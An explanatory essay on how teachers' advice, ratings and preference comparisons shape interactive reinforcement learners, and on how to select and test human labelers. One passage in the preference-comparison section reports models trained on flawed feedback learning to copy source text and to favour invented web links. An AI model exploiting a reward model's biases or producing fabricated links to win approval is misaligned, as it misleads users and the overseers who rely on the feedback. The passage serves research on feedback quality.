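# Choosing human teachers for interactive reinforcement learning

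## How a teacher's feedback reaches the learner

Interactive reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program or robot (the learner) learns a task partly by trial and error and partly from people (its teachers) who advise it, rate it or compare its attempts. Teachers are also called trainers, labelers or annotators, and many experiments use a program in their place. Teachers save time, since a learner with no prior knowledge starts by acting at random. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (Taylor, Nissen and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated soccer task in which three minutes of human guidance saved seven hours of learning. Teachers can also convey goals that nobody has managed to write down as a scoring rule.

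Teachers differ in skill, care and cost, so someone has to choose among them. How much the choice matters depends on how a teacher's mistakes affect the learner's behaviour, and those effects differ considerably between advice, ratings and comparisons.

### Learning from reward alone

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, use a small cleaning task. A robot stands at a table with a cup on one half and has to wipe both halves with a sponge. The *state*, one of 53, records what the hand holds, where the hand is, where the cup is and which halves are clean. The robot has seven *actions*: get, drop, go left, go right, go home, clean and abort. The *reward* is 1 for finishing the job and −1 for a failure, such as wiping where the cup stands, which ends the attempt. Every other step gives −0.01, which favours short routes. A *policy* is the robot's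 rule for choosing an action in each state, and the aim is to find one that collects as much reward as possible in the long run.

To get there, the robot keeps a *value* Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s: an estimate of the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After each step it corrects the estimate by a rule with the name SARSA:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

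Here r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, γ (0.9 in this experiment) discounts future rewards, and η (0.3) sets the size of the correction. Suppose the value of "clean" in some state is 0.5, and the robot tries it and fails. The reward is −1 and no further action follows a failure, so the new value is 0.5 + 0.3(−1 − 0.5) = 0.05. The robot usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one, so it will rarely clean in that state again.

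### Action advice

In the same experiment, a teacher sometimes proposes the next action, and the robot carries it out in place of its own choice. If the teacher proposes "clean" while the robot is holding the sponge over the left half and the cup is still there, the robot hits the cup, receives −1 and starts over. The robot loses one attempt, but the penalty also lowers the value of the proposed action, so the task's own reward counteracts the teacher's error. If the teacher keeps repeating the advice, though, the low value spreads to the steps that lead up to that action, because SARSA scores each step partly by the value of the action that follows.

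Milder mistakes are harder to spot. A needless "go home" costs 0.01 and another 0.01 to undo, and the values barely register it.

### Evaluative feedback

A teacher can instead wait for the learner to act and then judge the action right or wrong. It is unclear how the learner should interpret this judgement, and one early approach treated it as reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a 2011 system that counted approval as +0.5, disapproval as −0.5 and silence as 0. The system learned useful policies from people who gave consistent feedback and worse ones from people who didn't. With this approach, a mistaken "right" enters the learner's update as the reward r, and the undeserved value then spreads to earlier steps.

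TAMER, a 2009 method, instead fits a model of the person's ratings and picks the action with the highest predicted rating. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, treats the difference between a person's ratings and the task's reward as the central lesson of this line of work. The review also notes a 2017 finding that ratings depend on the learner's current policy, so a teacher may praise an action early on and criticise the same action later.

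*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposes treating "right" and "wrong" as labels on the action itself. Its method, Advise, uses two numbers that recur throughout this field. *Consistency*, C, is the probability that a judgement agrees with the best policy. *Feedback frequency*, L (called likelihood in the paper), is the probability that the teacher gives any feedback after an action. Cruz and colleagues apply both to action advice. The same C describes a much better teacher when the feedback is advice, because random guessing gives a C of 0.5 when choosing between "right" and "wrong" but only about 0.14 when choosing among seven actions, one of them correct.

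Let Δ be the number of "right" labels an action has received in a state minus the number of "wrong" ones. Taken by itself, the action is the best one with probability

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, a single "right" gives an action a 0.8 probability of being best, and a later "wrong" brings it back to 0.5. When only one action can be best, Advise weights each action by C^Δ × (1 − C)^(sum of the other actions' Δ). It then multiplies the result by the policy the learner has learned from reward.

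The harm from a teacher's mistake depends partly on how much the learner trusts the teacher. For example, a learner has four possible moves and, from its own experience, assigns a probability of 70% to the good one and 10% to each of the others. The teacher then wrongly says "right" after a bad move. If the learner assumes C = 0.8, it gives that move a weight of 0.8 and the other three 0.2 each. After multiplying and rescaling, the probability of the bad move rises from 10% to 31%, and that of the good move falls to 54%. If the learner assumes C = 0.95, the same mistake raises the probability of the bad move to 68%.

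Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the teacher. They scored each method on a scale where zero is a learner with no feedback. When the program labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, against 0.54 for a method that turns labels into reward. When the program labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise scored lower than the other method in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17) but still higher in Frogger. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a study with human teachers by Krening and Feigh, in which action advice took less training time than critique, performed better and gave users a better experience.

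### Preference comparisons

The third route asks less of the teacher. The teacher sees two short clips of behaviour, or two pieces of text, and picks the better one. The standard model of how people choose is the Boltzmann rule, which Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, describe as the dominant one in the safety training of language models. If option i has utility U(i) and option j has utility U(j), the teacher prefers i with probability

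P(i over j) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(U(i) − U(j))))

The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better option. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows the error rate approaches zero.

| Utility gap | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% correct | 52% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 99.8% |

β makes a teacher's error rate depend on the difficulty of the choice, while C is the same error rate for every choice. Under β, the teacher errs often when the options are close in utility and seldom when one is clearly better. Only the product of β and the utility gap matters, so a β measured on one utility scale can't be applied directly to another.

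The learner has no access to the utilities. It fits a *reward model*, a function r that scores behaviour, by minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Reinforcement learning then uses the model's scores as the reward.

Suppose the model scores clip A one point above clip B, which means it predicts a 73% chance that a teacher will prefer A. A vote for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model gave to B. A mistaken vote for B narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73, so one mistake moves the model almost three times as far as one correct vote. Over many votes, this does no lasting harm if the mistakes are random. With 73 votes for A and 27 for B, the changes cancel out and the gap stays at one point.

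Errors in the same direction do not cancel out, and here there is no separate task reward to reveal them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from OpenAI, reports that labelers in an earlier project liked summaries copied from the source text, and that the trained model copied heavily. The labelers rated the model's summaries highly, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) suggests that the labelers may have judged the summaries on completeness and ignored compression. Similarly, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. A reward model trained on such choices will tend to score invented links highly.

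### The single-teacher assumption

Almost all deployed systems of this kind pool many people's answers and fit them as though they all came from one person with fixed noise. Freedman and colleagues call this the single-teacher assumption, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) also criticize it in *The Expertise Problem*.

Fitting a single β to answers pooled from different teachers makes the model understate large utility differences relative to small ones. If half the answers come from a teacher with β = 1 and half from one with β = 3, the pool is right 84% of the time at a utility gap of 1, which matches a single teacher with β of about 1.67. At a gap of 2 it is right 94% of the time, which matches a β of about 1.37, so no single β fits both. Freedman and colleagues cite a general proof, by Shirali and colleagues, that one Boltzmann teacher cannot represent a mixture of them. Assuming one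 value for every teacher also causes problems with ratings. In the simulations of *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021), a learner that assumed C = 0.8 for eight quite different trainers did clearly worse than one that estimated each trainer's C. Later methods for comparisons likewise learn a separate weight for each teacher.

As evidence that real teachers are not interchangeable, Freedman and colleagues say that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three language-model projects. The originals mostly bear this out, with qualifications:

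- The 23% comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, give or take 2 points. That is for one subset of the data; the estimate for the whole training set is 73%. The researchers agreed with *each other* only 73% of the time on the same subset.
- The 37% comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, where agreement between crowdworkers and researchers was about 63%, on roughly 320 examples that the researchers suspected were a poor sample. They had picked crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and had not filtered on agreement.
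- The third project, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), does not fit the description. Its 72.6% is agreement among the labelers themselves, and a second group, who had taken no screening test, reached 77.3%.

Newer figures are similar. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for language models that follow instructions, recruited 16 annotators who had degrees and had passed a qualification test, and their average agreement was 67.0%.

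The rate at which two people disagree is not the rate at which either one errs. If they err independently and equally often, 37% disagreement implies that each is right about 76% of the time, and 23% implies about 87%. Disagreement also doesn't prove that teachers differ, since one noisy person would sometimes give different answers to the same question. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* provides better evidence of differences between teachers. Labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest, though this range reflects the difficulty of the comparisons as well as the labelers' proficiency.

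However, leaving out the labelers with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model in that project. In *Training language models to follow instructions*, reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of labelers outside it with 69.6%, a small drop. Both teams had already screened their labelers, so the single-teacher assumption may do little harm when the teachers are well chosen, but much more when they are not.

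### Simulated teachers

Most experiments on choosing teachers use programs in place of people. Griffith and colleagues marked the best action in every state by hand and had a program give the labels, so they could set C (the probability that a label is correct) and L (the probability that a label is given) to any value. When the teacher is a person, researchers don't know the true error rate or utilities, and they can't repeat the experiment a few hundred times.

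Simulated teachers are less realistic than human ones. Taylor and colleagues, who have used simulated teachers themselves, say it is unclear how they differ from people and when results carry over. Some differences are clear, however. A person who misunderstands one part of a task errs there every time, while a program set to be right 80% of the time (C = 0.8) is equally likely to err anywhere. People also tend to give less feedback as a session goes on. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that Advise later passed a test with human trainers, but many methods have had no such test.

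Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built the standard set of simulated teachers for comparisons. Each knows the true reward, and five of the six depart from perfect answers in one way:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | Follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Picks like Oracle, then flips 10% of answers |
| Skip | Declines when neither clip shows enough reward |
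| Equal | Calls it a tie when the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Discounts earlier moments, by 10% per step back from the end |

The authors concede that no one of these may match real behaviour exactly, and the code allows combinations.

Many later experiments use PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) as the learner. It first explores without a teacher, seeking out unfamiliar states, so that the first clips show something worth comparing. Then it cycles through asking for comparisons, refitting the reward model and improving its policy. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE rescores all its stored experience with the new model. This makes good use of scarce answers, but a mistaken answer can also change the reward for things the learner did long before the teacher answered.

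On four simulated walking and manipulation tasks, PEBBLE and an older method did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal. On the harder walking task, teachers who could skip or call a tie were more useful than Oracle. Both methods often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake, the two teachers that can give wrong answers. Mistake errs only 10% of the time. Labelers and researchers agreed 77% of the time, which would imply a higher error rate, about 13%, if both erred independently and equally often.

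## What to look for in a teacher: broad experience and consistent advice

The best performer at a task may not be the best teacher. Cruz and colleagues compared two teachers in their table-cleaning task, where both teachers and learners were programs, and the one with the better record at cleaning tables was the worse teacher. In the same task, a teacher who was right 80% of the time was little better than no teacher at all.

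### Specialists and polymaths

An agent can clean the table by a short route with 23 states or a long one with 31. Cruz and colleagues trained 100 agents without a teacher, for 3,000 attempts each. All had the same settings, including a 10% chance of a random action at each step, but some nearly always took the short route, some nearly always took the long one, and some used both about equally. Cruz and colleagues call these specialist-A, specialist-B and polymath agents, and look closely at one of each kind.

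| Agent | Mean visits per state | Standard deviation of visits | Reward per attempt | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist-A (short route) | 1,121.21 | 1,570.75 | 0.111 | 333.15 |
| Specialist-B (long route) | 1,561.15 | 1,628.70 | −0.178 | −535.18 |
| Polymath (both routes) | 1,307.51 | 947.96 | −0.004 | −12.82 |

The standard deviation measures how unevenly an agent spread its visits over the 53 states. Specialist-A passed through the middle of the short route thousands of times and never entered some of the other states, while the polymath visited every state.

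The gap in total reward makes the polymath look like a much worse cleaner than it was. The totals cover all of training, including the early failures, and combine how often the agent failed with how many steps it took. The visit counts can be used to separate the two. Multiplying mean visits by 53 and dividing by 3,000 gives about 20 steps per attempt for specialist-A, 23 for the polymath and 28 for specialist-B. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, and an attempt ends with a reward of either 1 or −1. On those figures, specialist-A, the top performer, finished the job in roughly 65% of its training attempts, the polymath in 61% and specialist-B in 54%.

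Specialist-A and the polymath then each taught 100 new learners, with a 25% chance of giving advice at each step. Specialist-A's learners gained reward a little faster than agents learning alone, but after about 400 attempts the two groups were collecting similar rewards. The polymath's learners improved faster and reached a higher level. They also behaved more alike, in that the number of times they visited a given state varied much less than it did among specialist-A's learners. The paper shows these differences as curves, without a statistical test.

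The likely reason is that a new learner wanders and eventually ends up on the long route, where specialist-A has to advise it. A teacher of this kind proposes the action with the highest value in its own table. Cruz and colleagues set every value to a random number between 0 and 1 at the start, and the values for a state change only if the teacher visits it. In a state it never visited, its advice is therefore an arbitrary choice among seven actions.

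A few visits may not be enough to fix this. Ten steps before the end of the task, the correct action is worth only about 0.33, because later rewards count for less. An action the teacher has never tried still has its starting value, which averages 0.5. A teacher with little experience of that state will therefore often recommend an action it has never tried.

The evidence favoring the polymath is weak, though. It comes from one agent of each kind in one small task, and all the teachers were artificial. Specialist-B did not teach at all, and the polymath may have been a better teacher than specialist-A for some reason specific to those two agents.

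### The state-visit rule

From this comparison Cruz and colleagues derive a rule for choosing a teacher T* from a set A of trained agents:

T* = argmin over i in A of σᵢ

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of agent i's visits across all states, and "argmin" means the agent with the smallest σᵢ. In a task with four states, an agent with 100 visits to each has a standard deviation of 0, and one with 190, 190, 10 and 10 has a standard deviation of 90, so the rule selects the first. Among the three agents in the table, it selects the polymath. Specialist-B would come last, although it had the most total experience.

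The rule can easily favor an undertrained teacher. An agent that has never trained has zero visits to every state, so its standard deviation is 0 and the rule would choose it, even though it has nothing to teach. If specialist-A had stopped after 300 attempts instead of 3,000, with its visits in the same proportions, its standard deviation would be about 157, and the rule would choose it over the fully trained polymath.

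Dividing the standard deviation by the mean number of visits solves the second problem. The results are 1.40 for specialist-A, 1.04 for specialist-B and 0.73 for the polymath, and specialist-A would still score 1.40 if it stopped early. It doesn't solve the first problem, since an agent can visit every state equally often and still learn the wrong action in each. Cruz and colleagues say that a good trainer should collect reward as well as have well-distributed experience, but the formula measures only how evenly experience is distributed. The formula worked in their study because all the candidates had trained for the same number of attempts with the same method.

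Visit counts could also be used to decide when a teacher should give advice, though the study did not try this. Specialist-A gave advice whether or not it had visited the learner's current state before. If it had given none in states it had seldom visited, its learners would have received less but presumably better advice, and it might have been a good teacher for the short route.

Human teachers have no visit counts to show how often they have been in each state, so anyone applying the idea to them has to find out which situations they have handled, or test them on situations from across the task.

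### What errors cost

In a second set of experiments, Cruz and colleagues directly varied the teacher's consistency C and feedback frequency L. They also varied *learner obedience* O, the share of advice that the learner follows, so at O = 0 the learner learns on its own.

When a teacher advised on a quarter of the steps, results at C = 0.75 were not significantly better than learning alone, and results at C = 0.8 were still similar to learning alone. At C = 0.95, they were close to those with perfect advice. A learner who followed only a quarter of the perfect advice still did much better than one without a teacher.

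More frequent advice did not make up for errors. Raising the frequency of advice (L) from 0.25 to 0.5, 0.75 or 1 made little difference at any level of consistency (C), and it slightly lowered the reward at C = 0.75.

One reason 80% is not good enough is that wrong advice does so much harm here. When the robot is holding the sponge over the half of the table where the cup stands, "get", "drop" and "clean" all end the attempt with a reward of −1, and "abort" throws away all progress. Only the three movements are safe. If one of them is the best action, half of the six wrong suggestions end the attempt at once. Right advice also helps less as the learner improves, because it would have chosen the correct action anyway, while wrong advice harms an experienced learner just as much as a beginner.

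Errors also accumulate over an attempt. Suppose an attempt takes 20 decisions, about the average for specialist-A, and the teacher advises on five of them. The chance that all five are advised correctly is C⁵, which is 33% at C = 0.8 and 77% at C = 0.95. The table extends this to teachers who advise more often.

| Consistency | 5 of 20 decisions advised | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 24% with no bad advice | 6% | 0.3% |
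| 0.8 | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |

An attempt can succeed despite some bad advice, so these figures are lower than the chance of success. If half of all bad suggestions ruin the attempt, the chance of getting through five pieces of advice is 59% at C = 0.8 and 88% at C = 0.95. The pattern is the same, though. Each additional suggestion is another chance to fail, so extra advice from a mediocre teacher can hurt.

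This result depends on the type of feedback. In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) found the opposite for right/wrong judgements, with errors mattering less when feedback was more frequent. Their task was Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. They created 36 simulated teachers, with accuracy and availability each ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Each "right" added 1 to the learner's reward and each "wrong" subtracted 1.

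The two results are compatible. In Mountain Car, a wrong judgement doesn't end the attempt, and the learner can average many judgements of the same action. At 80% accuracy, a correct action earns an average bonus of 0.6 and an incorrect one an average penalty of 0.6, so more judgements make the difference clearer. Below 50%, correct actions are penalised on average and incorrect ones rewarded, which fits the finding that performance dropped most when accuracy fell to 40%. In the cleaning task, the robot carries out each piece of advice immediately, so wrong advice does harm before any averaging can happen.

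Even mostly correct feedback can be too frequent. In *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) simulated robot arms with two to seven moving joints. When a movement took the hand further from its target, the teacher could flag it, and the learner would undo it and try another. The researchers varied the chance of feedback from 0 to 99% and found that the best value depended on the arm's complexity and how much the learner had already mastered. They recommend changing the frequency as the learner improves.

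### Obedience

Cruz and colleagues found that, with poor teachers, learners who followed only a quarter of the advice did much better than learners who followed all of it. With good teachers, obedient learners did better. The researchers describe low obedience as an effective way to suppress bad advice.

Obedience in these experiments is a fixed rate that does not depend on whether the advice is right. A learner acts on advice with probability L × O, so following a quarter of constant advice is equivalent to following all the advice of a teacher who speaks a quarter of the time. With a teacher at C = 0.8, cutting obedience from 1 to 0.25 removes three quarters of the good advice along with three quarters of the bad. Lower obedience therefore helps when the teacher does more harm than good, but it is no substitute for a better teacher.

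Changing obedience over time makes more sense, and Cruz and colleagues suggest starting it high and lowering it as the learner gains experience. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested a version of this in Mountain Car, with learners that stored advice and could reuse it when they returned to the same state. One learner that always reused stored advice did well for the first few attempts, but as wrong advice accumulated, the car could no longer build up enough speed and the learner got stuck. Another reused advice 80% of the time at first and less with each attempt, and it continued to do better than an agent learning alone.

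The simulated teacher in that comparison was right 94.87% of the time. In the cleaning task, a teacher that accurate was almost as useful as a perfect one, but the learner used each piece of advice for only one step. When a learner stores advice and never questions it, even a 5% error rate can eventually ruin its behaviour. With a teacher who was right only 47% of the time, storing advice worked less well than using it once and forgetting it, even when the learner followed the stored advice less and less over time.

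### Errors that gather in one place

When Cruz and colleagues set C to 0.8, the errors were random, and simulated teachers' errors usually still are. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026), for example, describes its two advisors by frequency (0.5 for both) and accuracy (1.0 and 0.9). Studies also differ in what they count as an error. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), an incorrect teacher always proposes the action it rates worst, so a teacher with 80% accuracy does more harm than an equally accurate one whose errors are random.

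A specialist's errors cluster in unfamiliar states. Suppose a teacher is always right in 80% of states and always wrong in the rest, for an average consistency of 0.8. If the errors were random, five suggestions in a row would all be right 33% of the time. With this teacher, the chance is 100% while the learner stays in states the teacher knows and 0% while it stays in the others. A teacher who errs at random also tends to correct a mistake the next time the learner visits the same state, while a specialist repeats it. Measuring average consistency only in states the specialist knows would miss these errors.

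Cruz and colleagues did not measure the consistency of specialist-A or the polymath, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two teachers' learners came from the number of errors and how much from where the errors occurred.

Human errors also cluster, though not always because the teacher is ignorant. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), twenty university students taught a learner in Mountain Car after a five-minute introduction that included the solution. Ten recommended "left" or "right", and ten judged the learner's last action. They had half a second to respond at each step, though they could adjust this. The recommendations were right 94.87% of the time, and the later simulations based their figure for a realistic teacher on this trial. The judgements were right only 48.47% of the time, slightly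 worse than chance.

Most of the wrong recommendations came in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. The researchers think the students knew what to do but answered too late, after the car had passed the point where it mattered. Elsewhere, a late recommendation was usually still correct, because neighbouring states call for the same action. A late judgement of the learner's action was far more likely to be wrong, because an untrained learner had often switched actions at random by then. If this explanation is correct, the same students would have been much better judges in a slower task, and their low score was due more to the setup than to their ability.

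General rules are another source of concentrated errors, because a rule that is right in many states can be wrong in the same few every time. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that harmless-looking advice to go up whenever on a ladder made learning much worse in a simple game environment without threats.

A teacher who knows only a small part of the task can do harm even by advising only on that part. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* also compared Mountain Car teachers who knew the whole track, the left slope, the lower half of that slope, or only the bottom of the valley, and who gave no advice elsewhere. Learners whose teacher knew only the bottom of the valley ended up worse than an agent learning alone. The paper attributes this to the learners following the stored advice for too long after it had stopped being useful.

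### Other tests of the best performer

Independent evidence from Pac-Man also supports judging teaching ability separately from performance. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) trained six agents that differed in how they took future rewards into account. Each agent then taught new learners, giving one piece of advice every four steps, up to 1,000 pieces. The most helpful teacher overall scored 2,608 points when playing alone, compared with 3,634 for the top scorer. The agent with the lowest score, 2,493, was almost as good a teacher and improved every type of learner.

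The two good teachers both had consistent scores. The standard deviation of their scores was 28% of the mean, compared with 33% to 48% for the others. Score consistency differs from evenness of state visits, but it is more practical to measure in people because it only requires watching someone do the task several times.

A second experiment makes the finding look weaker. Fachantidis and colleagues trained 30 agents with identical settings and compared each one's playing record with its learner's score. Steadier agents tended to be better teachers, with a correlation of −0.3 between relative variation and the learner's score. Higher-scoring agents also tended to be better teachers, with a correlation of 0.3 that narrowly missed statistical significance. Correlations of that size account for only about 9% of the variation, so steadiness and the teacher's own score were similarly poor guides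 to teaching ability.

Fachantidis and colleagues also give a reason for the gap that is unrelated to unfamiliar states. An expert's best move is best on the assumption that the expert will also make the moves that follow. A learner that takes one suggestion in four has to continue with its own policy, and may be unable to exploit the position that the advice led to. The paper therefore looks for advice that is good on average, whatever the learner does next. Someone choosing a teacher for a beginner might reasonably prefer one who recommends safe moves over brilliant ones.

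Recent work on language models also suggests that better performers are not always better teachers. *Residual Advantage* (2026) adapts a teacher model to a smaller student model learning to solve mathematics problems. The adapted teachers guided their students better but solved fewer problems themselves, scoring 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points below the original teacher's 44%. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) finds that a model's benchmark score does not show how well others will learn from its successful demonstrations.

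Broad experience can have a drawback, however. *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) trained models on recorded routes through an environment with some heavily penalized states. Models that had seen only expert routes had the same problem as specialist-A: they could not find a valid way back from states that experts avoid. Models trained on interactions that included mistakes and recoveries could in principle learn to recover, but they did poorly when the task was to avoid the penalized states. A learner may need a polymath to learn how to recover from such states and a specialist to learn how to avoid them, which is one reason to choose a teacher for each question instead of one for the whole task.

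### Human teachers

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (Moreira, Rivas and colleagues, 2020), eleven people aged 16 to 24 taught a simulated robot arm to sort objects by colour and shape. Each person chose the robot's actions for 100 consecutive steps early on, and the robot then learned alone for 300 attempts. Robots with human teachers collected an average total reward of 590, compared with 607 for those with an artificial teacher and 370 for those with none. The difference between human and artificial teachers was not statistically significant.

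In this experiment, having a teacher made far more difference than having the best teacher. Differences between teachers mattered mainly at the start. One teacher began with wrong advice and another with almost perfect advice, and their learners ended with totals of 561 and 630. By the end of training, all the learners performed about equally well.

However, bad teaching could do little harm in this design. Advice stopped after 100 steps, and the robot stored each advised action with the reward that followed, so a mistake became an example of what not to do. Moreira and colleagues repeat the warning that the agent with the most reward is not necessarily the best teacher, but they leave choosing teachers to future work and do not test the state-visit rule.

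Evidence also comes from people teaching people. In *Tips From the Top*, a series of studies with 8,693 participants, adults played a game after reading advice from earlier players. Advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the others. Readers still believed it had helped them more, though nobody had told them how well their advisers had played. The best players had written more advice, and readers apparently took the greater amount as a sign that the advice was better.

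According to The Psychologist, a magazine, the researchers think performance is misleading in at least some ordinary situations, but they do not conclude that it is never a useful sign. The magazine adds that the longer advice might have helped if readers had had more time to absorb it.

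## Testing teachers before training begins

The most direct way to measure a candidate's reliability before training is to ask questions with known answers and count the correct ones. For action advice and right/wrong judgements, the share of correct answers estimates consistency, C. Preference comparisons need one more step, because a teacher's error rate depends on how far apart the options are.

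### From a test score to β

If p is the chance that a teacher picks the better option and the gap is the difference in utility, solving the Boltzmann rule for β gives

β = ln(p/(1 − p)) / gap

If a teacher is right on 80% of pairs with a gap of 2, then p/(1 − p) is 4. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing it by the gap gives a β of about 0.69. The same β predicts that this teacher will be right 67% of the time at a gap of 1 and 94% at a gap of 4, so testing the teacher on pairs with those gaps can show whether the rule fits this person.

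Researchers seldom know the gap, and they can't work out β without it. A teacher with β = 1 facing a gap of 2 is right 88% of the time, and so is a teacher with β = 2 facing a gap of 1. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because the model would predict the same choices if every utility were ten times as large and every β a tenth as large.

Freedman and colleagues compare teachers on the same pair of items. If P is the chance that a teacher picks the *worse* item, they compute ln(1/P − 1), which equals the teacher's reliability, β, times the gap in utility between the items. A teacher who picks the worse item 20% of the time scores 1.39, and one who picks it 5% of the time scores 2.94. The second teacher's β is therefore 2.1 times the first's, whatever the gap is. When the researchers know the gap, they can divide by it to get β, as they did in an example where the "teachers" were COVID-19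 tests and they had set the utilities themselves. The comparison assumes that both teachers see the same gap, so a teacher who simply cares more about the difference between the items will look more reliable.

They simulated the procedure on two teachers with true β values of 0.01 and 1. After 1,000 random steps, they estimated both values and rescaled them so that the higher one was 1. The mean squared error over 100 runs was 0.061. They describe this as accurate, but it means a typical error of about 0.25, nearly all of which must be in the weaker teacher's estimate because the rescaling fixes the other at 1. The procedure can usually tell a near-random teacher from a good one, but I would not expect it to distinguish a β of 0.01 from one of 0.2.

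The formula also fails at extreme scores. A perfect score, which is common on a short test with easy questions, gives an infinite β.

### What a short test cannot tell

A score of 80% on 50 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or nearly 6 percentage points. The table shows how this error affects the estimate of β if every pair has a gap of 2.

| Questions | Standard error | 95% range for accuracy | Corresponding β |
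|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points | 62–98% | 0.26–1.83 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 69–91% | 0.40–1.16 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 74–86% | 0.54–0.89 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 78–82% | 0.62–0.77 |

In the table-cleaning task, advice that was right 75% of the time was no better than no advice. A teacher with that accuracy could score 80% on a 50-question test by chance, so a score of 80% can't rule out a useless teacher. If the pass mark on such a test is 75%, a teacher who is right 80% of the time has about a one in five chance of failing, and a teacher who is right 70% of the time has about the same chance of passing.

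Picking the top scorer adds another error. If 20 candidates each answer correctly 80% of the time, the best of them will score about 90% on 50 questions by luck. On a second test with new questions, that candidate would likely score closer to 80%.

The difficulty of the questions also affects how precisely a test can estimate β. If the pairs are so close that the teacher picks the better one only 55% of the time, the standard error of β after 50 such pairs is larger than β itself. With 50 pairs that the teacher gets right 80% of the time, it falls to 26% of β. It is lowest, at 21%, when the teacher is right about 92% of the time. Even easier pairs are less informative because almost everyone gets them right.

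Real preference data contain many near-ties, so testing an annotator can require checking many answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges a share of the pairs carefully and answers the rest at random. They calculated how many answers an expert must inspect to tell a fully careful annotator from one who is careful on, say, 80% of pairs. On three of four datasets it took 100 to 500 answers, and on the fourth, where one response was usually clearly better, it took far fewer. These are best-case figures because they assume the inspector knows how the whole population would split on each pair. An annotator might produce 1,000 answers a week, and a company that can afford to have experts check several hundred of them could have the experts do the annotation instead. The paper's alternative is to ask annotators some questions twice, which doesn't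 require knowing the correct answers.

### How OpenAI screened its labelers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes an early screening process for this kind of work. The team hired about 40 contractors, whom it chose on four criteria:

- agreement with the researchers on which texts were sensitive, meaning toxic, sexual, violent, political and so on
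- agreement with the researchers on how to rank several model outputs
- the quality of the candidate's own answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7
- the candidate's own account of which topics and cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about

The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two and 6 out of 7 on the third, and made the final choice subjectively. If the rankings were as hard as those in OpenAI's earlier summarization project, where researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, then 75% is a demanding cutoff that some of the researchers might have missed themselves.

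It is unclear how much the screening achieved. The unscreened second group agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened group did, but the screening aimed mainly at sensitivity to harmful content, which agreement does not measure. The second group, which produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened group. This suggests that InstructGPT was not overfitted to the 40 contractors' preferences, but both groups came from the same vendors, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

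### Hidden check questions

Candidates who are careful during an entry test may later get tired or careless, so developers also mix check questions into the ordinary work. An *instructed* check tells the annotator which answer to select, so it tests only whether they are reading. A *golden question* looks like any other item but has an answer the developer already trusts.

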